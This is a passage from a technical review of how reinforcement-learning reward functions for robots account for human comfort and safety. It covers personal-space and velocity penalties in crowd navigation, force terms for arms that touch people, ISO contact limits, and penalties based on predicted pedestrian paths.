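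The penalty is also small compared with the other terms in this reward function. At full speed the robot earns about 0.25 points of progress per quarter-second step, and the distance penalty takes away at most 0.1. A robot that brushes past someone on its way to the goal still gains points on every step. The standard reward function has the same penalty but gives 1 point for reaching the goal instead of 10, so this comparison somewhat understates the penalty's usual relative weight.

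The graded field gives every point near a person a cost that falls off smoothly with distance. It is a sum of four bell curves, one for each of Hall's zones (intimate, personal, social and public):

φ(d) = Σ A · exp(−(d − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the person's centre, μ is the distance at which a zone's curve peaks, σ is how widely the curve spreads, and A is how much the zone counts.

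| Zone | μ | σ | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.20 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 m | 0.90 m | 0.05 |

With these values the field is 0.41 at half a metre, 0.22 at one metre and 0.06 at two. (A version stretched along each person's heading did worse on most measures.) The program adds up the fields of everyone in view and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that a dense crowd can't produce an unlimited cost. It then averages the result over the area within 5 m of the robot, giving more weight to points near the robot. This average is the robot's intrusion cost, C, and at each step the added reward is

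−15 × (C now − C one step earlier).

The robot loses points when it moves into people's space and gains points when it moves out. Soualhi and colleagues credit the improvement to this dense feedback, which the robot receives long before it is in danger of touching anyone.

The published settings suggest a more specific explanation. The weighting around the robot is so broad, with a standard deviation of 3.3 m, that it blurs the fine detail of the field. Suppose the robot and one person are both discs 0.3 m in radius. A new calculation from these settings gives a penalty of about 0.26 points for closing the gap between them from 2.4 m to 0.5 m, but only about 0.02 more for closing it to 0.2 m. The robot is therefore penalized almost equally for a polite pass and a rude one. The term mainly discourages it from heading into places with many people. That fits the sample paths in the paper, where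 robots trained with the field swing wide around the crowd.

The robot also regains most of the points it loses by approaching someone. The term rewards changes in C, so the robot earns points back when it moves away, and the gains and losses nearly cancel over a whole run. This is close to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Discounting leaves a small remainder, about 1 percent of C at each step. A robot that crashes doesn't regain the points it lost on the way in, but that loss is minor next to the 10-point penalty.

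If this is right, the field mainly helps the robot learn sooner to stay out of trouble, and it adds little lasting preference for giving people room. Much longer training could then narrow the gaps again, though nobody seems to have checked. A term that penalized C itself at every step would create a lasting preference, but it might make the robot reluctant to enter a crowd at all. Soualhi and colleagues chose the change in cost because it gives a less noisy learning signal.

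Experiments with people support the idea of a graded penalty. In the first of two experiments by Neggers and colleagues, 32 participants walked down a corridor while a humanoid robot came the other way at 0.35 m/s, passing at one of nine distances between 50 and 130 cm from centre to centre. Average comfort rose smoothly from 4.1 out of 7 at the shortest distance to 6.7 at 110 cm. Each extra ten centimetres made a significant difference up to about 90 cm, which leaves roughly 46 cm between the robot's side and the person's, more than twice the distance at which the standard penalty stops.

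### Half a metre can be safe or dangerous

Distance alone also doesn't show whether a robot and a person are about to collide. If they move side by side at 1.5 m/s, half a metre apart, the gap stays the same. If they move towards each other from the same distance, each at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes at 3 m/s and they touch in 0.17 seconds. The standard reward function gives both situations a penalty of zero.

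Maddumage and colleagues designed their penalty around the head-on case. They assumed a reaction time of half a second, in which the two would cover 1.5 m before either responded. With the room needed to stop, they put the minimum safe gap at 2.5 m. Their penalty for each person comes from

R = −A · exp(−c[(v + 1)^−1.8 · x² + (v + 1)^0.2 · y²]),

where v is the relative speed, x is how far the robot lies ahead of the person along the direction of relative motion, and y is how far it lies to the side. The constants A and c make the formula match the standard collision penalty at contact, and make it fade out at a gap of 0.2 m when nobody is moving relative to anyone else. As the relative speed rises, the penalized zone stretches forwards and becomes slightly narrower. Behind the person it shrinks a little too.

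For bodies half a metre in radius, the size used in the paper's own example, the penalties come out as follows.

| Situation | Gap | Relative speed | Standard proximity penalty | Relative-velocity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking side by side | 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking head-on | 0.5 m | 3 m/s | 0 | 0.24 |
| Passing in opposite directions | 0.05 m at the side | 3 m/s | 0.075 | 0 |

The head-on penalty is already about 0.22 when the gap is 2.5 m, close to its maximum of 0.24. The last row is more worrying, because at high relative speed the zone becomes so narrow that a robot can speed past five centimetres from someone's elbow and receive no penalty. The formula is correct in the sense that the robot was not on a collision course, but the person would probably not agree that the pass deserved no penalty. Soualhi and colleagues similarly complain that this reward concentrates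 on imminent collisions without representing what people find comfortable.

Maddumage and colleagues trained four navigation methods in crowds of five, once with the standard distance penalty and once with their own velocity penalty, then tested each policy on 500 runs per crowd size. With the velocity penalty, the success rate of SARL, the EPFL group's method, rose from 44 to 59 percent among 20 people. LSTM-RL, which processes people in order of distance, improved from 53 to 68 percent among 15 people but slipped from 99 to 97 percent among five. SOADRL, which has a separate input for fixed obstacles, did worse in the larger crowds, including a drop from 51 to 43 percent among 15 people. Further training with fixed obstacles removed that deficit, except that the velocity penalty still did slightly worse than the distance penalty among 20 people.

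The researchers also measured the minimum time to collision, meaning how soon the robot would have hit someone at the worst moment if everyone had kept moving in a straight line. This time rose for three of the methods and fell slightly for LSTM-RL, whose robot may have been manoeuvring more aggressively near people. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied between training seeds, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The success rates also count collisions and timeouts together as failures, so we can't tell how many of the extra successes were avoided collisions.

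In *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026) analysed recordings of robots moving through public crowds on three continents. The room people left a robot grew roughly in line with its speed and depended only weakly on their own. A penalty based on relative velocity instead treats the two speeds as interchangeable. In their second experiment, Neggers and colleagues likewise found that people were less comfortable with a faster robot, and a later review, *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, notes that this applies mainly at short distances.

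A newer reward function uses the robot's own speed. In Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, the comfort penalty for each person within half a metre is

0.15 × (1 − d/0.5) × (1 + v/v_max),

so it grows as the robot gets closer and doubles when the robot is at top speed. The weakness is in v_max. The researchers trained for top speeds anywhere from 0.2 to 2 m/s, and a robot crawling flat out at 0.2 m/s gets the same doubling as one racing past at 2 m/s.

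Vaglio and colleagues also reward the robot for stopping when someone is within 1.5 m in front of it, and penalize it for driving on. Their best policy reached its goal in 95 percent of test runs, but it stopped in only 32 percent of the time steps when a person was in that zone. It was within half a metre of someone about 16 percent of the time. More stopping isn't always better. A conventional planner in the same tests stopped twice as often but ran out of time in a fifth of its runs.

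### What distance and speed leave out

In *SocNavGym* (2023), Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues argued that crowd rewards of this kind were built to avoid collisions, and that engineers had chosen their thresholds arbitrarily. Their objection went beyond speed. A distance penalty is the same whether the robot approaches from in front or from behind, although people experience the two differently. In an earlier experiment by Neggers and colleagues, people standing still were less comfortable when a robot passed behind them than when it passed in front or at the side. The penalty is also zero when a robot interrupts two people talking by driving between them, as long as they stand far enough apart.

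Kapoor and colleagues replaced the distance penalty with a neural network trained on people's opinions of how much a robot disturbs a scene. They compared the two rewards in three simulated rooms, with 100 test runs each. In the most complex room, the robot ran out of time in 53 percent of runs with the distance penalty and 4 percent with the learned penalty, and it hit a person once with each. In the second room, the learned penalty cut timeouts from 50 percent to 8 percent, but collisions with people rose from none to six. The robot with the distance penalty may have avoided collisions there partly because it timed out in half its runs and so had fewer chances to hit anyone.

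The robot with the learned penalty also had a much better discomfort score in the most complex room (−5.4 against −22.4), but the same network supplied both the score and the robot's reward, so the comparison favoured that robot. Agreement with human raters is a better test. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) uses this test on a later learned measure, which also accounts for how urgent and risky the robot's task is, and finds that the measure matches people's ratings more closely than the usual formulas do.

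## What happens when a robot arm's reward ignores the force of contact?

A robot crossing a crowd never has to touch anyone, so its reward function can treat every touch as a failure. But a robot arm has to touch a person to take a screw from their palm, pull a sleeve over their arm or put a spoon in their mouth, so a proximity penalty would penalize it for doing the task at all. Once they touch, distance also can't distinguish gentle contact from harmful contact, because it is zero both when the gripper's fingertip rests on the person's palm and when the gripper drives their hand into the table.

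Speed is a better guide to force than distance is, since a slow touch is usually a soft one. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) built *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated tasks in which a safety program normally stops the arm before it can hit anyone. They judged this too restrictive for handovers, so in those tasks the program instead slows the arm to 5 mm/s before contact. But an arm that has trapped a hand against a table can press harder and harder while its distance from the hand stays at zero and its speed barely changes. To discourage that, the reward function needs a term for force.

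### Taking a screw from a simulated palm

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to pick small objects out of an open hand. They simulated a UR3e, a small industrial arm, with a two-fingered gripper. The hand is a flat, half-kilogram plate that appears in a new position in each run, and the object weighs two grams. At each step the policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, then chooses a small movement. It receives no force reading, so the arm can't use contact force to adjust its movement and has to learn in advance how slowly to approach the palm. A run ends when the gripper takes hold of the object, or after 150 steps.

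The reward function has four terms, each multiplied by a weight:

- **Reach:** 500 points for contact, and before that a small penalty at each step equal to the distance to the hand.
- **Force:** 50 − F points on contact, where F is the force pressing into the palm, in newtons.
- **Jerk:** a penalty for changing the size of the movement from one step to the next.
- **Proximity:** a reward for large movements far from the hand, which shrinks to nothing as the gripper arrives.

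The paper gives separate force formulas for contacts below and above 50 N, but both simplify to 50 − F. A 10 N touch therefore earns 40 points and a 100 N impact costs 50. (The printed jerk term has a plus sign, which would reward jerky movement. The text describes a penalty, so this is probably a slip.)

The researchers then retrained the arm with parts of the reward switched off, a method called ablation. They tested each version in 1,000 simulated runs and counted a violation whenever the force exceeded 50 N.

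| Version | Reach | Force | Jerk | Proximity | Violations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% | Frequent hard impacts |
| RF2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% | As quick as RF1 |
| RF3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | not stated | Over-cautious |
| RF4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | not stated | Steadier speed, still abrupt at the hand |
| RF5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% | Quickest of the safe versions |

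The reward with only the reach term (RF1) does not penalize hard impacts, and discounting makes an early arrival worth more, so the arm learned to hit the hand hard. Adding the force term removed three quarters of the violations without slowing the arm, so most of the hard impacts under RF1 had not helped it arrive sooner.

Doubling the force weight made the arm too cautious, but this was remedied without lowering the weight, which is still doubled in RF4 and RF5. The force term applies only at contact, so the arm had to learn during training where along its path to slow down. The proximity term provides that information by rewarding large movements early and withdrawing the reward near the hand. The jerk term narrowed the spread of speeds, but without the proximity term the arm still arrived too abruptly.

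Three weights differ between RF2 and RF5, so it is harder to tell how much each term contributed to the fall from 13 percent to 0.2 percent. The last two terms may also be tiny. If the formula measures movements in metres, an arm moving about a centimetre per step earns or loses less than a point from them over a whole run, compared with 500 for contact. If it uses movements scaled to run from −1 to 1, as reinforcement learning programs often do, the terms could add or subtract tens of points. Mulkana and colleagues don't give the maximum step size, so we can't tell which measure the formula uses.

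The 0.2 percent figure is also inexact. The paper elsewhere counts one violation in 1,000 runs, which would be 0.1 percent, and a single violation in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6 percent. The arm also failed to complete the task in about 13 percent of runs, and some of those may not have involved any contact. Still, these uncertainties are far too small to explain the difference between 0.2 and 52 percent.

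### What a newton is worth

The table below adds the reach and force terms for a single contact, leaving out the smaller terms and discounting.

| Force on the palm | Reach only | Force weight 1 | Force weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 500 | 540 | 580 |
| 50 N | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 N | 500 | 450 | 400 |
| 300 N | 500 | 250 | 0 |

An arm that never touches the hand scores slightly below zero because of the distance penalty. Hitting the hand at 100 N in every run therefore earns far more than staying still under every weighting in the ablation. The tolerated collision probability for this impact is 100 percent, as it was for the seven driving rewards that gave a crash a higher score than staying parked.

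A larger weight helps less than one might expect, because it also increases the reward for gentle touches. If w is the force weight, a successful run ends with a 10 N touch and a bad one with a 100 N impact, and staying still scores zero, the tolerated probability is

q = (500 + 40w) / 90w.

The highest risk of a hard impact that is still worth taking under the reward is 100 percent when gentleness has a weight of 10 and 50 percent when it has a weight of 100. No weight brings that risk below 44 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, an engineer would have to stop rewarding gentleness and penalize hard impacts separately. If a safe contact earned 500 points, a run with a 100 N impact would have to total −49,500.

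Like the robots in crowds, the trained arm did much better than these figures suggest, because it can usually arrive a little later and more softly, and the reward function favours this. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so each step of delay reduces the points for contact by about 1 percent. With a force weight of 1, a touch at 10 N is still worth more than an impact at 100 N even if it comes up to 18 steps later. If a step lasts a sixtieth of a second, as the simulator settings suggest, that is a delay of 0.3 seconds, while the trained arm takes half a second to reach the hand. Doubling the weight extends the acceptable delay to 37 steps, or about 0.6 seconds. That fits the over-cautious behaviour of RF3, though Mulkana and colleagues don't offer this explanation.

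Another weakness of the straight-line formula is that the 50 N limit has no special effect on training. Going from 49 to 51 N adds the same penalty as going from 5 to 7 N. Nine touches at 5 N and one impact at 95 N receive the same total penalty as ten touches at 14 N, although only the first set exceeds the limit. To discourage rare hard impacts, an engineer needs a penalty that rises faster than the force does, or a sharp extra penalty at the limit.

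### Where the 50 newtons come from

Mulkana and colleagues describe 50 N as the force above which a person feels discomfort, citing two papers from 2023. One models contact forces in activities of daily living. The other, *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human–Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023), calculates how hard a robot pinches a trapped body part. The force rises until the robot's safety controller detects it, then keeps rising while the arm brakes. Because this paper models what the robot does, it is an odd source for a comfort limit on an open palm. The 50 N figure is best read as a round working number.

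Industrial safety standards set their limits more carefully. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016) covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The current standard for such workplaces is ISO 10218-2:2025. Its British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), incorporates most of the specification's requirements and lists contact limits in an annex that serves as guidance. ISO still publishes ISO/TS 15066 but has marked it for revision, and had already warned in the 2016 introduction that the force values would probably change.

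Both documents distinguish two kinds of contact. In transient contact, as ISO defines it, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil. In quasi-static contact, it can clamp the body part against something else. People tolerate a brief knock better than a sustained squeeze. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, the pain threshold for an impact is typically about twice that for pinching. A single limit of 50 N therefore allows a squeeze that may be much more painful than a knock of the same force.

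The limits also depend on the part of the body. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), describes early reference limits for impact force, clamping force and pressure across a simple model of the whole body. The insurers then worked with the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds by pressing a small plunger against volunteers. ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the onset of pain, well short of injury.

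Contact within these limits can still hurt. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 values and became unbearable only above them. Like the specification, the study uses the third quartile of the subjects' thresholds as the representative value, so about three quarters of the subjects have begun to feel pain at that value. Few of the subjects who continued to their maximum bearable pain had even minor bruising.

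Pressure needs a separate limit because the same force hurts more over a smaller area. Fifty newtons over 10 cm² is 5 N/cm², but over 0.5 cm² it is 100 N/cm². The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad contact such as a padded arm. The ContactRL reward function depends only on force, so pressing with the flat of a gripper earns the same reward as pressing equally hard with its corner. It also counts only the force straight into the palm. Bathing and dressing involve a lot of sliding contact, which combines pressing with sideways force and has a separate category in ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with moving machine parts.

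ISO 10218-2 covers a factory worker handing a screw to a robot, but generally not someone being fed or dressed by a robot at home, because the standard excludes healthcare, aids for physically impaired people and consumer products. Engineers who build care robots can use its limits, but they were written for workplaces that only working adults may enter.

### Comfort in simulated care

Simulators for care robots include force in the reward function in different ways. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) has six tasks, including scratching an itch, feeding, dressing and bathing, and adds a comfort score to the reward for finishing each one. Depending on the task, the score consists of up to seven penalties for fast movements, force in the wrong place, more than 10 N of force near the right place, spilled food or water, food entering the mouth too fast, force from clothing,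 and high pressure from large tools.

Separating force from pressure made sense, because a robot lifting someone's arm has to push hard but can spread the load. The robots still didn't lift gently. They often raised the arm with the thin edge of the tool, which put high pressure on the skin and lost them many points. Because the reward function penalized that pressure, the robots' behavior suggests that training had not found a better method. The best of the four robot models succeeded in only 8 percent of its lifting runs. Erickson and colleagues also limited the strength of the robots' motors to make high forces less likely, so any gentleness in the results isn't entirely due to the reward.

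Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, built a much faster simulator with five similar tasks. Its rewards specify a target force: 3 N for scratching, and 1 N for feeding and brushing teeth. If x is the actual force divided by the target, the force part of the reward is

x · exp(−x),

which peaks when the force is on target and fades towards zero as the arm presses harder. For scratching, the program multiplies this by a similar factor for speed.

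An optional second reward represents the person's preferences. Its force score is 1 inside a preferred range, by default 1.5 to 3.5 N, and drops quickly outside it. The two scores for a scratching arm are as follows.

| Force on the arm | Scratching, force factor | Preference score for force |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 N | 0.37 | 1 |
| 6 N | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| 15 N | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3,000 N | 0 | 0 |

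Neither score ever becomes negative, so an arm that presses with 3,000 N for one step loses only what it could have earned in that step, then carries on scratching. A reward of this shape would explain why the itch-scratching arm in the study of iterative reward design scored well despite pressing that hard. The preference reward's only contact penalty is for repeated touching, to discourage poking, and it penalizes a single hard blow no more than a single light tap.

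The bathing task has the weakest protection against excessive force. The robot receives a wiping reward of 3 points whenever the sponge is near its target and presses with any force above zero. Without the optional preferences, a robot that scrubs the skin raw gets the same wiping reward as one that wipes gently.

The two simulators and ContactRL also define comfortable force differently. ContactRL's limit is 50 N and Assistive Gym's penalty starts at 10 N, while no simulated person in Assistax prefers more than 5 N. The tasks differ, but people's preferences do too, and a robot trained around one set of preferences may handle another badly. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained robots with five simulated people who cared especially about speed, then tested them with 625 others. Scores dropped markedly, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to the new preferences, even though they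 received each person's preferred ranges of force and speed. The drop was much smaller when the robots had trained with more people or with a randomly selected group.

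## What happens when the reward ignores where people are going?

The centres of a wheeled robot and a pedestrian are 2 m apart, and the two are heading for the same spot on paths that cross at right angles. The robot moves at 0.5 m/s and the pedestrian at 1 m/s, and each is a disc 0.3 m in radius. The table shows their motion in quarter-second steps, assuming neither turns or slows down. The last column gives the robot's reward under the standard reward function, which Zhou and colleagues still use.

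| Time | Robot to crossing point | Pedestrian to crossing point | Gap between them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.89 m | 1.79 m | 1.40 m | 0 |
| 0.25 s | 0.77 m | 1.54 m | 1.12 m | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 0.64 m | 1.29 m | 0.84 m | 0 |
| 0.75 s | 0.52 m | 1.04 m | 0.56 m | 0 |
| 1 s | 0.39 m | 0.79 m | 0.28 m | 0 |
| 1.25 s | 0.27 m | 0.54 m | 0.002 m | −0.10 |
| 1.5 s | – | – | contact | −0.25 |

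The robot receives no proximity penalty until it is two millimetres from the pedestrian. Before then, it earns the same reward whether the pedestrian is walking towards it or away.

A robot can still learn to anticipate people's movements under this reward. Training values each action by the rewards that follow it, so the collision penalty gradually lowers the value of the moves that led to the collision. But the robot has to learn this from collisions, and it needs to know which way people are moving. Zhou and colleagues' policy receives each pedestrian's position and size but not their velocity, so it has to infer direction from successive positions.

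### Penalizing the path ahead

In 2022, Liu and colleagues proposed a reward that looks ahead. At every step, a separate program predicts where each person will be over the next five steps. The policy receives these predictions as part of its state, and the robot loses points if it is now in a place where someone is about to be. The penalty is

20 / 2ᵏ,

where k is the number of steps until the person is due there. A robot in a spot that someone will reach on the next step loses 10 points, and for a spot five steps away it loses 0.625. If it overlaps several predicted positions, only the largest penalty counts.

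Even the smallest of these penalties is larger than the most the robot can earn for progress in one step. Progress earns 2 points per metre, so at its top speed of 1 m/s the robot earns at most 0.5 points in a quarter-second step.

In the crossing above, with straight-line predictions, the robot would lose 2.5 points at 0.75 seconds, 5 at one second and 10 at 1.25 seconds. The first penalty comes half a second before contact, when the robot and the person are more than half a metre apart.

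However, the formula compares the person's future positions with the robot's present one, and ignores where the robot is going. Suppose the robot and the pedestrian again start 2 m apart, equally far from the point where their paths cross, and both move at 1 m/s. The robot stays clear of the pedestrian's path until the last quarter-second, then enters it and hits them without ever receiving the prediction penalty. So the penalty works best at discouraging the robot from standing in someone's way or cutting slowly across in front of them.

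Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulated crowds of up to 20 people who did not react to the robot. In the harder crowd, people differed in size and speed and sometimes changed destination. They ran each robot 500 times in each crowd. Time in people's paths is the share of steps the robot spent in a spot that a person actually occupied within the next five steps.

| Prediction | Success, harder crowd | Time in people's paths | Success, easier crowd | Time in people's paths |
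|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 16.1% | 82% | 14.9% |
| Constant velocity | 87% | 7.0% | 94% | 4.5% |
| Learned predictor | 89% | 4.2% | 94% | 3.1% |
| True future positions | 90% | 1.7% | 94% | 3.0% |

Nearly all the gain in success came from the simplest method, which assumes that everyone keeps walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Perfect foresight added at most three percentage points, a difference too small to confirm with 500 runs. Liu and colleagues point out that ORCA pedestrians tend to walk straight when nobody is near, so a simple method can predict their paths easily. But better prediction kept the robot out of people's paths more often in the harder crowd. Successful trips also took no longer than they did without prediction.

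The experiment doesn't show how much of this is due to the reward. The robot with no prediction lacked both the penalty and the forecasts in its state, and the missing forecasts alone might explain the difference.

### What the penalty adds

A later study, *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), helps to separate the two. The researchers ran the trained robot that Liu and colleagues had published 1,250 times in a similar crowd, and it hit someone in 13.2 percent of runs. They then trained new robots with the same rewards for arriving, colliding and making progress, and added other parts one at a time. All the new robots received forecasts. The last column shows results from a crowd in which a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, a third faster than anyone in training.

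| Robot | Collision rate | Time in people's paths | Collision rate with rushing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' robot | 13.2% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| Forecasts, no path penalty | 7.3% | 10.6% | 25.8% |
| The same, with estimates of forecast error | 5.9% | 8.8% | 23.0% |
| The same, with a penalty for entering people's paths | 5.1% | 6.7% | 19.5% |

The robot with no path penalty collided about half as often as Liu and colleagues' robot, but spent more time in people's paths. Yao and colleagues had changed several training settings as well as the reward, so this comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect. The last two rows are a fairer test. In those rows, adding a penalty reduced collisions by less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between training runs, but reduced time in people's paths by about a quarter.

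I think forecasts in the robot's state prevent many of the collisions, and the penalty mostly makes the robot more considerate.

 
That is worth having, since a person whose path the robot keeps blocking has to stop or swerve. (Replacing the penalty with a limit on such intrusions cut collisions further, to about 3 percent.)

### When the forecast is wrong

A wrong forecast puts the penalty in the wrong place. Suppose someone is walking at 1 m/s and the program predicts a straight path for the next 1.25 seconds. If the person turns sharply left, they end up almost 1.8 m from the predicted spot. The robot loses points for standing on the predicted path, which is now empty, but not for standing where the person is actually going. If it moved left to clear the predicted path, it is now in the person's way because of the forecast.

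Yao and colleagues try to limit this problem by estimating forecast error. For each person, the program compares earlier predictions with where the person actually went and keeps a running estimate of the error. At one of its settings, the estimate grows by 9 cm whenever the real error exceeds it and shrinks by 1 cm whenever it doesn't. These changes balance out when the estimate covers nine errors in ten. The program then widens the penalized zone by the estimated error, so the zone is wider around a person who keeps turning than around one who walks straight. But the zone widens only after a forecast has failed, so it may be too small the first time a person turns sharply.

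More accurate forecasts don't necessarily help either. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested two kinds of forecast on a self-balancing robot in a lab. A conventional planner, rather than a learned policy, chose the robot's movements ten times a second. Its forecasts either assumed that people would keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, or came from S-GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. Volunteers walked naturally, marched straight ahead without avoiding the robot, or set off one way and quickly turned back.

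When S-GAN made 20 guesses, its average error was 26 to 35 cm, compared with 33 to 46 cm for constant velocity. The S-GAN figure probably counts only the closest of the 20 guesses, which the robot can't identify in advance. With a single guess, S-GAN beat constant velocity only when people walked naturally. Neither version made a detectable difference to how close the robot came to people or how soon it arrived. With 10 to 20 trials per condition, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a planner that corrects itself ten times a second may gain little from a slightly better forecast.

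The constant-velocity method was most accurate for the volunteers who walked straight ahead, with an average error of 33 cm. Encounters with such people can still be dangerous, because they leave the robot to do all the avoiding.

### People who don't walk like the model

*Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines unpredictability differently, as how far a pedestrian's movement departs from the ORCA collision-avoidance rule. By that standard, someone who walks straight through a crowd without avoiding anyone is highly unpredictable.

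They modified SARL, the EPFL group's method, in three stages. They began by training the robot among erratic pedestrians, whose movements were a mixture:

(1 − ρ) × ORCA movement + ρ × random movement.

ρ varied from person to person, and its maximum rose to 0.5 during training. Next, they added a network that estimates each person's ρ from their past movements. Finally, they changed the proximity penalty so that it starts at 0.2 + ρ metres. The robot can pass a perfectly regular pedestrian (ρ = 0) at 20 cm without losing points, but it has to stay at least 70 cm from someone with a ρ of 0.5 to avoid the penalty.

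They tested each version in 100 crowds of up to 20 people, some following ORCA, some following a learned policy and some walking in straight lines. The original robot hit people 153 times, with at least one collision in 26 percent of runs. Training among erratic pedestrians reduced this to 39 collisions, in 13 percent of runs. Adding the estimate of ρ without changing the reward raised the total to 84. The new penalty reduced it to 28, in 11 percent of runs.

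Most of the improvement in this test therefore came from more varied training. The difference between 13 and 11 percent is too small to mean much over 100 runs. Stronger evidence for the new penalty comes from 500-run tests among erratic pedestrians, where only the version with that penalty kept its success rate up as pedestrians moved more randomly. A larger fixed distance for everyone didn't work as well, because the robot often moved too cautiously to reach its goal in time.

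Pohland and colleagues also tried the robot among real people. It gave extra room to people who stood still or stopped suddenly, because the ORCA pedestrians in its training never stood still. The extra distance is harmless in an open hall, but a narrow corridor may not have room for it. The researchers suggest that changing speed might work better there.

### Round and heading-aligned fields

An engineer could skip the forecast and penalize the space in front of a person more than the space behind. Soualhi and colleagues tested this by comparing the usual round version of their graded field with one aligned with each pedestrian's direction of motion. All the results, including the rows with no added term, come from their circle scenario.

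| Method | Field | Collision rate | Closest approach | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph | None | 13% | 0.48 m | 11.1% |
| AttnGraph | Heading-aligned | 15% | 0.57 m | 11.7% |
| AttnGraph | Round | 12% | 0.65 m | 6.6% |
| MultiSoc | None | 11% | 0.48 m | 12.5% |
| MultiSoc | Heading-aligned | 10% | 0.51 m | 13.8% |
| MultiSoc | Round | 10% | 0.58 m | 9.2% |

The heading-aligned field had little effect on collisions, and robots trained with it spent about as much time close to people as robots trained without a field. Its one advantage over the round field was slightly shorter trips. Robots trained with it also didn't learn to pass behind people. With either field, close approaches were split almost evenly between people's fronts and backs.

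Soualhi and colleagues blame the learning process. In a dense crowd, people keep changing direction, and the aligned field turns with them. The penalty at a given spot can then jump even though the robot has done nothing different, which makes it hard for the robot to learn which actions were good. The round field depends only on distance and changes smoothly.

Another possible reason is that these robots received people's positions but not their headings, so their penalty depended on something they could only infer. Liu and colleagues' robot, however, received the same forecasts that its penalty used. If that explains the difference, the result is evidence against basing a penalty on information the robot lacks, but provides little evidence about whether direction matters. Retraining these robots with headings added to their input would test this.

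### What a person wants to do

Liu and colleagues call their robot "intention-aware", but by intention they mean only where someone will walk in the next few steps. All the experiments so far in this section test intention in that sense. Researchers also use the word for what a person wants to do and for what that person expects the robot to do. Someone's path may not reveal either of these until it is too late for the robot to react.

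A driver approaching a yellow light may stop or speed up, and an autonomous car waiting to turn across their lane has to predict which. A penalty based on a single predicted position works badly here, because averaging the two possibilities puts the driver's car halfway into the junction, where it wouldn't be whether the driver stopped or sped up.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a traffic light that might turn red. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, while stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. The chance that the light would turn red was either 95 or 5 percent. Stopping had the lower expected cost at 95 percent and accelerating did at 5 percent, but most people chose to stop in both cases.

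The usual model of human choice can't reproduce this. It makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(θ × expected reward), where θ represents how reliably the person picks the better option. Whatever the value of θ, the better option is never the less likely one. Kwon and colleagues used a model from behavioural economics, cumulative prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and may mind losses more than they value gains. For a loss, it replaces the true probability p with

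pᵟ / (pᵟ + (1 − p)ᵟ)^(1/δ).

With δ at 0.7, for example, the driver treats a 5 percent chance of a ticket like an 11 percent chance. This model predicted people's choices much better when the risk was low, and about equally well when it was high.

People here erred by being too cautious. A car that expected them to accelerate would have waited unnecessarily but hurt nobody. It is dangerous when a driver speeds up instead of stopping, and Kwon and colleagues examined that mistake only with simulated drivers.

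Ten people also tested the idea by stacking cups with a real robot arm. A stable tower earned a certain 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 on average. With the usual model, the arm predicted that people would choose the unstable tower for its higher average. People built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials, and the arm often reached for the cup they wanted. With the other model, the arm got in the way less and the pair finished sooner. In this task, an arm that wrongly predicts a person's goal can reach for the same cup as the person, even if it tracks their hand perfectly.

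### What a person expects of the robot

People also predict how robots will move. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) built this into a planner in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*. Their simulated person chooses movements by looking several steps ahead, weighing progress and effort against closeness to the robot. In simulation, both the person and the robot took shorter, smoother paths when the person looked ahead than when they didn't. But the researchers programmed the person's expectations, so the simulation doesn't test what real people expect a robot to do.

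The planner also allows for people who are unaware of the robot or leave safety entirely to it. A variable β is 1 for someone who takes the danger into account and 0 for someone who doesn't. When β is 0, the planner predicts the person's movements as if closeness to the robot didn't matter to them. The robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each movement it observes.

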